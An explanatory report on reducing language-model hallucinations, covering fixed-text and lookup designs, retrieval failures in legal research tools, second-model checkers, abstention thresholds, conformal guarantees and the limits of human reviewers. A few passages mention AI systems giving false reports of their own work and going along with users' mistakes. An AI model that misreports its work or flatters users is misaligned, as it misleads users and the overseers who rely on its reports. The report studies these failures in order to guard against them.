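The airline could set a limit for grade 4 errors, reject any design that can't credibly meet it, and choose among the rest by expected harm and cost. If the limit is too low for a trial to verify, the design has to enforce it. For example, the software could answer every question about allergies with fixed text from the catering department. The airline would still have to test whether the software recognises such questions, but writing thousands of them for the test would cost little.

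### How estimates mislead

Borrowing a hallucination rate from someone else's test is an easy mistake. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summarising, cites reported rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in that field. A hospital producing 100,000 outputs a month could therefore use published research to predict either 1,470 false ones or 61,600. The percentages may also have different denominators. Few of these studies would help estimate harm. The checklist cites a review of 30 of them, in which only one analysed the risk to patients.

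The 1.47% is an average over 18 different set-ups. Asgari and colleagues, who worked for a company that makes note-writing software, tested each set-up on 25 consultations. One set-up, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while another produced three. All the model-written notes came from GPT-4, so a hospital that used the average would be relying on an old model and a mixture of designs that it would never use.

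Choosing the best of many versions biases the estimate in the other direction. After several rounds of changes to the prompt, one set-up had no major omissions in its 25 notes, down from 61. The company had tested successive versions on the same consultations, so the improvement may partly be specific to those cases. Even without that problem, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is consistent with a true rate as high as about one note in nine. A team that expects to adjust its design should set some questions aside at the start and use them only once, on the version it means to build.

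## Designs that look facts up or check them

Once a team has estimated which false statements would do the most harm, it can change where the facts on those subjects come from or how they are checked. The options range from designs that don't rely on the model for any facts to designs that rely on it for nearly all of them and check its output afterwards. An airline can combine designs, for instance by using a form for refunds, a lookup for baggage fees and an unchecked model for questions about what to see in Lisbon.

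### Leaving the model out of the risky step

The safest way to tell a customer a claim deadline is to display the policy's own text, so the model never generates the deadline. For example, when a customer asks about bereavement fares, ordinary software can show the relevant paragraph of the policy with a link to the claim form. The model can answer questions on other topics.

The system still has to recognise which questions should get the fixed text. A menu button does this reliably if customers use it, but a program that sorts free text will miss some. In the earlier estimate, the airline's assistant got 800 of 10,000 refund questions wrong each month. If a sorting program sends 97% of the 10,000 to the fixed text, the model answers the other 300 and, at the same error rate, gets 24 wrong. The real number would probably be higher, because oddly worded questions are hard for the model too.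 But even if the model got half of the 300 wrong, the total would fall from 800 to 150.

This design needs little experimental evidence, because its main benefit follows from how it works. But the text may be out of date, customers may misread it, or it may not cover their case. Somebody also has to maintain the text, and customers get a general rule when they might have preferred a personal reply. The design doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as drafting a legal brief, because nobody can write the answers in advance.

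### Letting the model interpret while code fetches the fact

Language models are good at working out what a customer means, and an airline can use one only for that. For example, a customer might write, "My grandmother died and I flew home yesterday. Can I still get the cheaper fare?"

1. The model turns the message into a few fields: fare type "bereavement", already travelled "yes", question "eligibility".
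2. Ordinary code checks that each value is on a list of allowed values, and asks the customer if one is missing.
3. The code looks up the rule for that combination in a table that the pricing department maintains.
4. A template turns the result into a sentence: "Bereavement fares are not available after travel."

The model can't invent a rule or repeat last year's, but it can misread the customer. If it wrongly records "no" for "already travelled", the code will fetch a real rule for a different situation, and the answer will look as authoritative as a correct one. The reply should therefore include the interpretation ("You told us that you have not travelled yet"), which customers can check even though they may not know the fare rules.

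This design is easy to test. A tester writes down the correct fields for a few hundred messages and a program compares them with the model's, so no expert has to grade the answers. Most of the work goes into the table and the new fields and templates that each new type of question requires. Developers may also want to let the model rewrite the template's stiff sentence in a warmer tone, but the model could then change the number. The code should insert the number after the model has finished, or compare the final text with the table.

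### Why a fixed format does not make an answer true

The first step relies on structured output, a feature that makes a model's reply fit a set format. One way to do this is with a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next. At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others:

new probability = old probability ÷ total probability of all allowed tokens

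In the invented example from the start, the model gave "90" a probability of 0.5, "30" (the correct deadline) 0.3 and "60" 0.1. Suppose the remaining 0.1 is on tokens that aren't numbers, and the format requires a number. The probability of "90" then rises from 0.5 to 0.56 (0.5 ÷ 0.9). The format guarantees a number but makes a wrong one more likely. If the forbidden tokens include the start of "I don't know", the format also removes the model's only way to abstain, so a required field should always allow the value "unknown".

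Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction. Grammars can guarantee that a reply has the right structure. Worked examples in the prompt, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning make errors less likely, but none of them guarantees that the content is correct.

### Retrieval and the places where it fails

With retrieval, the model still writes the answer, but it has documents to write from. In a common version, the software splits the documents into passages and represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and passes them to the model, which answers with citations. This suits questions whose answers don't fit in a table, such as how two fare rules interact.

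Retrieval has reduced hallucinations in legal research tools, but not to anywhere near zero. Legal research companies adopted it early, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims in spring 2024 with 202 legal questions. They counted a response as hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, without any documents, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

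A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on about one question in six. But it gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the questions, so nearly half of its full answers contained a hallucination.

Magesh and colleagues looked for what went wrong by comparing each tool's answers with the documents it had fetched. One answer could go wrong for several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

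| Cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search fetched poor sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for instance because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly, often about a relevant source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

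Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate shows that Westlaw did worse because of reasoning errors, which contributed to hallucinations on about 20% of all questions, compared with 5% for Lexis+ AI. Poor searches contributed to hallucinations on about 7% of questions for Westlaw and 8% for Lexis+ AI. Better search software would have done little to close the gap, so a team should find out which part is failing before paying to improve one.

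The search can return the wrong source because passages on different subjects can use similar wording. Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, by relying on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. A passage can also be on the right subject but out of date. Lexis+ AI described one rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. An airline that keeps old fare pages online runs the same risk, and can reduce it by using code to filter the pages by date and fare type before the search.

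The model may misread a document even when it has the right one. One court decision mentioned that the company behind the game Second Life had promised to recognise players' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool wrongly reported that the court itself had recognised it.

A model can also cite a real source for something that the source does not say. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the narrow sense that its link worked. Air Canada's chatbot similarly misstated the airline's policy while linking to the page with the correct version. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation isn't enough in law, because the source must also support the claim for the relevant court and date.

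A badly designed filter can make errors harder to spot. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool hid citations to overruled cases but kept the statements that relied on them. If so, the tool hid the citations that would have helped readers check the claims most likely to be false.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because these products have changed since 2024. But the errors have not stopped. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker doesn't measure how often current legal tools are wrong, since its count also depends on how much lawyers use them. On harder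 questions in several fields, the best model in the HalluHard benchmark still had a hallucination rate of about 30% with web search.

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' accuracy depends on fetching the right text. They asked models multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, first without documents, then with the right documents, and finally with versions altered to mislead, for instance by changing the date a law took effect. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that looked misleading. The table gives the share of right answers, and guessing would score 25%.

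| Model | No documents | Right documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

The two more capable models gained the most from good documents and lost the most from bad ones. If r is the share of questions for which the search finds the right documents, and every other question gets misleading ones, Gemini's accuracy with retrieval is

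97.5% × r + 14.0% × (1 − r)

This exceeds the 70.5% it scores unaided only if r is above about 68%. On medical exam questions, where Gemini scored 86.9% without documents and 89.7% with good ones, r would have to be above 96%. These thresholds are pessimistic, because most failed searches return something irrelevant, which does less harm than a text designed to mislead. But a fare page from last year closely resembles a document with an altered date. Retrieval is therefore most valuable for facts the model doesn't know, and riskiest where the collection contains old or conflicting versions. The main ongoing task is keeping that collection clean.

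### Checks by code

After the model writes its answer, a program can check parts of it at almost no cost. For example, it can look up whether a booking, an account or a software package exists, or calculate whether the figures in an invoice add up.

An existence check is less reliable when the register it searches is incomplete. The airline's booking system contains every booking, so a reference that is missing from it must be wrong. Legal databases have gaps, however. CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, had no entry for 132 of the genuine citations tested in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). A program that treated every missing case as invented would have wrongly flagged all 132. Language models that could also search the web did better, with GPT-5 wrongly flagging 25.0% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.9%.

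A false reference can also pass a lookup if it matches something real. One model cited a case called "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, a location in a published series of court opinions. The case at that location is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A booking reference may likewise belong to another passenger, and a package name may belong to an attacker who registered it. Comparing two facts is much safer than looking up one, so the program should check that the case name matches the location and that the surname matches the booking reference. For packages, a company can keep its own list of approved names that an attacker can't add to, though somebody has to approve each new package.

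Code can also compare the values in an answer with those in the source. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), from the software company FlowX, describes a score that combines exact and approximate matching with arithmetic across fields. The method needs a threshold, which the paper sets using 15,090 labelled responses. Because it relies on this threshold, the method estimates which answers are wrong, and the "zero" in the title is better read as an aim.

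Numbers are hard to check automatically. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic checker of financial text with human judgements on 50 samples. The checker missed 1.1% of overt hallucinations but 46.6% of errors in the size of a figure. It also raised false alarms on correct figures, mostly because a model had written them in a form such as "$5 million". An airline can avoid much of this trouble by storing its deadlines and fees in one format.

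### Checks by a second model

Many teams use a second language model to check whether a paragraph supports a sentence, because code alone can't do this. The checker receives the source and one claim, and classifies the claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. Each claim adds a delay and the cost of another model call.

A checker needs the source document to do much better than guessing. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers a checker catches and the share of good answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. The checkers scored at most 0.587 without the document and at least 0.775 with it.

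Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and asked them to judge 3,396 claims. Each model accepted between 3.5% and 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Missing support was harder to detect than contradiction. Overall, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted and 15.4% of those that it did not address.

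One of the unsupported claims was that an appeal concerned leaving the scene of an accident. The decision gave only the section number of the law that makes this an offence, and at least six of the seven models wrongly marked the claim as supported, apparently by drawing on outside knowledge of what the section covers. A lawyer might also accept the claim, so strict labelling accounts for some of the errors. But a checker that fills gaps from its own knowledge could approve last year's deadline for filing a claim when the policy it is given contains no deadline.

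Liu and colleagues tested checkers that had to find the sources themselves. They took excerpts from real legal briefs and seeded half of them with errors such as invented cases, altered quotations and wrong page numbers.

| Checker | Planted errors caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with legal and web search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code (a coding agent) with Opus 4.8 and search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

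GPT-5 did much better with search, but about six in ten of its flags were still false alarms. It took an average of 15.3 steps to check an excerpt, which typically contained two citations. In the error types the researchers examined, over a third of its misses happened because it ran out of steps. It caught only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. The checkers also unexpectedly found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before language models were in use.

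False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, 20 of which contained hallucinations that experts had marked. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the good reviews. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which the researchers had trained for the task, caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1%. Suppose that these rates held for the airline's 100,000 answers a month, of which 2,000 are false:

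| Checker | False answers caught | False answers missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,700 | 300 | About 300 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 0 | About 21,700 |

The second checker would be useful only if the airline could review nearly a quarter of its answers. The test included only 20 hallucinations, so the true catch rate for Opus could be from about 64% to 95%, and the figure of 300 missed answers is a rough guess.

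The same effect makes published detector scores unreliable. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector with an F1 score of 0.763 on a standard test. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. The score fell to about 0.40 on answers from two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time. Test design also inflates some scores. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that a method that looked only at the wording did no better than chance on models' freely generated answers. On some other tests, the prompt already contained the answer, so a detector could score well without detecting hallucination.

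Some systems also have a model rewrite the answers that a detector flags. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector missed 203 answers that people had marked as hallucinated, so the system never repaired them. About one in five of the answers it flagged had no marked error, so rewriting them could not improve them and could make them worse.

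### Whether a different model makes different mistakes

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models grading other models also overrated those less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of judge and found that both tended to make mistakes in the same places. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reported a similar problem in panels of judge models, with nine judges counting as only about two independent votes.

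Other results look more encouraging. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether these figures are low depends on how often the models are wrong. Suppose overlap means the cases two models both get wrong, as a share of the cases at least one of them gets wrong. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, independent errors would overlap by about 5%, so an overlap of 16% would be about three times what chance would produce.

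In Demir and Canbaz's results, the models' errors overlap only partly. All seven models were wrong about eight of the 3,396 claims. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened with fewer than one claim in ten million. Yet each model got far more than eight claims wrong, so many errors were not shared by all seven. Demir and Canbaz suggest majority voting as one way to use these differences, but it would probably do worse than the best single model. At least four of the seven models were wrong about 158 claims, or 4.7%, while the best model was wrong about 3%. Sending a claim for review whenever any model flags it as doubtful makes better use of the differences, though it raises more false alarms.

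Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%, which still left more than four errors in ten undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest other model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The study is small, and its single author had to discard some of the records.

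### When a checker can settle the matter

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check a model's output conclusively. Lean is a language in which people or models write theorems and proofs precisely enough for software to check. A small core program confirms that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. However often a model hallucinates while searching for a proof, the program will reject any invalid step.

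In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in theoretical computer science, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Roughly, it states that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm can solve every problem with n variables in fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Refuting it means showing that for every such c, however small, some algorithm can do this when n is large. The refutation came with a proof that Lean had checked, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, so nobody had to trust the model that produced it.

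Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't confirm that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. If the definition of an algorithm let a single step do unlimited work, for example, the theorem would be easy to prove but irrelevant to the real hypothesis. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. In this case there was other evidence too. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026).

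An airline can get some of the same benefit. A program can check that the coded rules allow a refund, whatever the model has written. But if the coded bereavement rule omits the condition about travel, the program will approve every claim that Air Canada's policy would have excluded under that condition. Many important statements, such as "this patient takes a blood thinner", can't be proved from rules because they depend on facts about the world. A checker can only compare them with a record, which may be wrong.

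### Matching threats to designs

The table gives the first design to consider for each threat. A team can add abstention or human approval to any of them.

| Threat | Design to try first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An invented or outdated deadline | Display the policy text, or have code fetch the deadline from a table | Nobody updates the text or the table |
| The right rule for the wrong fare | Have the model fill in fields, and show the customer what it understood | The customer overlooks the mistake |
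| A missing condition | Use fixed text that always includes the conditions | The customer stops reading too soon |
| An error in an answer that draws on several documents | Use retrieval, with code to filter out old documents and a second model to check each claim | Both models misread the same passage |
| A real source cited for something it does not say | Give a second model the source and one claim at a time | The checker accepts a claim that the source never addresses |
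| An invented booking reference | Look up the reference together with the surname | The booking is right but the request is wrong |
| An invented software package | Allow only packages on the company's own list | An approved package has a flaw |
| A wrong figure copied from a document | Have code compare the figure with the source and check the arithmetic | The units differ, or the source is wrong |
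| A false report of the system's own work | Have code write the report from the log of actions | The log shows that a step ran but not whether it worked |

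## Designs that decline to answer or ask a person

Some answers remain unconfirmed even after lookups and checks. A system can decline to give them or pass the question to a person. Both options have drawbacks, so a team needs a rule for when the model should answer.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer is worth B, a wrong one costs C and declining counts as zero. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering is worth on average

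p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is above zero only if

p > C ÷ (B + C)

With B = 1 and C = 9, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the same rule into test questions, so that grading stops rewarding guesses. Each question states a confidence target t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. For t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. Putting B = 1 and C = t ÷ (1 − t) into the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

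Declining is rarely free. If the airline's assistant declines, an employee takes a call that costs C$10, so a right answer saves C$10. A wrong refund deadline costs C$650 but also saves the call, so C is 640 and the threshold is 640 ÷ 650, or 98.5%. For a wrong baggage allowance, which costs C$100, the threshold is 90%. A wrong answer to a general question costs C$2, less than the call, so on cost alone the assistant should answer every general question. The airline therefore needs a separate threshold for each type of question.

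Ordinary code should apply the confidence threshold, because models that were told the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt still guessed too often. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does.

### Estimating the chance of being right

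The estimate that needs the least extra computation uses the token probabilities the model already computes. Software averages the logarithms of the answer's token probabilities, and a low average is a warning that the answer may be wrong. But many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. The probabilities also mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording, since the model splits probability among "30 days", "thirty days" and "a month". In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, they still ranked a right answer above a wrong one about three times in four.

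A team can also ask the model how confident it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Some were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers scored the stated probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

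The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was better, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Flash-Lite put nearly all its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and was badly overconfident about spatial puzzles and about exact words in well-known books. Flash-Lite was among the most recent Google models in the test, so a team can't assume that a newer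 model is better calibrated.

High-confidence errors matter most because they pass any confidence threshold. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted four from ChatGPT, nine from Perplexity and 19 from Meta AI on 60 legal cases.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures the agreement by meaning, so different wordings of one answer count together:

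1. The software samples several answers to the question.
2. It groups those that mean the same thing, often by using a model to check whether each answer implies the other.
3. It computes H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

If four of five answers give a deadline of 30 days and one gives 90, H is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. If all five agree, H is zero, even if all five give 90 days and the right deadline is 30.

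Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured how much these confident errors matter. On trivia questions, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 75% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. But methods based on entropy could not always achieve low error rates. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, they could not bring errors among the given answers down to 15% without declining nearly every question.

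As a remedy, Phillips and colleagues tested a correctness probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether its answer will be right. Combining the probe with entropy generally improved the results, though not reliably on the hardest medical questions. The probe requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service don't have. All four models tested were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the leading models.

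### What a conformal guarantee covers

None of these scores is a probability that a team can compare with 98.5%. Conformal methods get around this by setting the cutoff from questions whose answers the team already knows. In the basic version, called split conformal prediction, the software gives each known right answer a score for how badly it fits the model's expectations. It then sets the cutoff so that a share of about 1 − α of those right answers score below it, with a small correction for the size of the sample. For a new question, it keeps every candidate answer that scores below the cutoff. The guarantee is

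P(the right answer is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one. But the software may keep both "30 days" and "90 days", which doesn't help a customer. Newer methods return a single answer or none, but their guarantees differ. Some limit the expected share of all questions, including those the system declines, that it answers wrongly. A system that answers 20% of questions can meet a 10% limit of this kind even if half its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore aim for a guarantee about the questions the system does answer, which is the kind an airline should ask for.

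The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the known and new questions were shuffled together, no one could tell which were which. A change in the fare rules breaks this assumption, as does a storm that fills the queue with cancellation questions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested changes in the mix of cases. On synthetic data, the standard method lost its guarantee. When used to detect hallucinations, it stayed roughly on target, but its results varied more than those of a method designed for such changes.

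Even without a shift, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. A system that is wrong in 1% of its answers overall may be wrong in 8% of those about refunds, so the airline should calibrate refund questions separately.

No method can avoid declining a certain share of questions. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions and the target is α, the best possible system declines only questions that it would have got wrong. If it declines a share a, its remaining error rate is (μ − a) ÷ (1 − a), which is no higher than α only if

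a ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits this limit to Kotte, who showed that it applies to every method with this kind of guarantee. To cut an 8% error rate to 1%, the airline's assistant would have to decline at least 7% of refund questions. With a realistic confidence score, it would have to decline many more.

### The price of fewer errors

The next table uses invented figures for 1,000 refund questions, 80 of which the model would get wrong. A wrong answer costs C$650, and a handover to staff costs C$10.

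| Answer only if confidence is at least | Answered (coverage) | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Handed to staff | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 (100%) | 80 | 8.0% | 0 | C$52,000 |
| 80% | 900 (90%) | 25 | 2.8% | 100 | C$17,250 |
| 95% | 800 (80%) | 10 | 1.3% | 200 | C$8,500 |
| 99% | 600 (60%) | 3 | 0.5% | 400 | C$5,950 |
| Decline everything | 0 (0%) | 0 | – | 1,000 | C$10,000 |

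The airline removes 55 errors by giving up the first 10% of coverage, but only seven by giving up the last 20%, between the 95% and 99% rows. Giving up that last 20% is still worthwhile because the seven errors would cost C$4,550, while handing over the 200 questions costs C$2,000.

The 98.5% threshold applies to each question, or at least to each group of similar questions, so the average error rate in the 95% row can mislead. That average is 1.3%, but the 200 questions that the row adds to the 99% row have an error rate of 3.5%, which is above the 1.5% that the threshold allows.

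A high rate of declining is no proof of a good confidence score, as Claude Opus 4.8's invented references showed.

A reasonable objection is that people who get no answer may turn to a worse source. Suppose one in five customers whom the assistant turns away asks a general chatbot instead of waiting for staff, and the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time. If the airline counts its customers' losses as its own, each handover then costs C$34 on average (0.8 × C$10 + 0.2 × 0.2 × C$650). The threshold falls to about 95%, and the 95% row becomes the cheapest, at C$13,300 against C$15,550 for the 99% row.

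There is little direct evidence about how many people leave after a system refuses to answer. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) comes closest. It found, in an experiment with 577 people, that seeing more errors made people use an AI less, so a system can also lose users by answering too much. The harm from not answering is clearer in medicine, where Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing had more potential for severe harm than the advice of any system they tested. An airline can reduce the problem by making its refusals useful, for instance by linking to the right policy and stating the wait time for staff.

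### People as a fallible check

A person who reviews the model's answers will miss some of the false ones, and researchers have measured this escape rate in several settings. Many teams nevertheless assume that the reviewer will catch false answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, and participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

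Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. Time was a better sign of whether they had missed one. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of that gap may be the time they spent fixing what they found. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

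Experts in other fields do no better on average. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that judges teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. They also rarely acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

The largest drop in accuracy comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions were categories, not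 text from a language model, so the study shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can sway an expert but not how often a chatbot would sway one.

Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks odd on the page, which probably makes it easier to catch than a fluent false statement. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot.

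These are mostly laboratory results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and that research on how people oversee AI at work is only beginning. An experienced claims clerk who knows the fare rules may catch more than 40% of wrong deadlines, while a tired one late in a shift may catch less than that.

### When errors are rare or time is short

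Better models make the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because their errors are rarer and people are more likely to miss what they seldom see. On a personal blog, Vivian Voss describes two classic experiments. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and detection fell by 10% to 15% within half an hour. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe reported that trained observers searching images missed about 7% of common targets but 30% or more of rare ones, even after a warning.

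Attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have had mixed results. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that letting people correct their last response reduced misses, but only marginally when the search was hard. Searching an image differs from checking a sentence against a policy, so the exact percentages may not apply.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern with code. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it suggests that a single good answer can make people less vigilant.

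Time pressure has a simple limit. If V is the number of outputs, L the time that a proper review of one takes and C now the reviewers' total time, then real review requires

V × L ≤ C

*Flow-by Flow* (2026) sets out this condition and supports it with evidence from patent offices. When a promotion leaves examiners less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming contests, participants also stopped their usual reviews of small pieces of code when time ran short.

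Reviewing the airline's 100,000 answers a month would take 5,000 hours at three minutes each. Five reviewers working 120 hours a month each would have about 22 seconds per answer, which is hardly enough time to find the right fare rule.

### What helps reviewers

Making errors visible helps most. Participants in the coding study readily found defects when a failed check and a comment pointed to them. Similarly, a program can help a claims clerk by comparing the deadline in a reply with the one in the policy and highlighting the two numbers if they differ.

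Case-by-case warnings also helped in a randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), though it's unclear from the trial which part of the display helped. Training alone had not protected the 44 doctors in an earlier trial, which NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received flawed advice reasoned significantly worse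 than those who received good advice.

Other interface changes affected people's feelings more than their ability to catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *PaperTrail* (2026) matched each claim in an answer with its evidence, which lowered people's trust in the model without clearly changing how much they relied on it.

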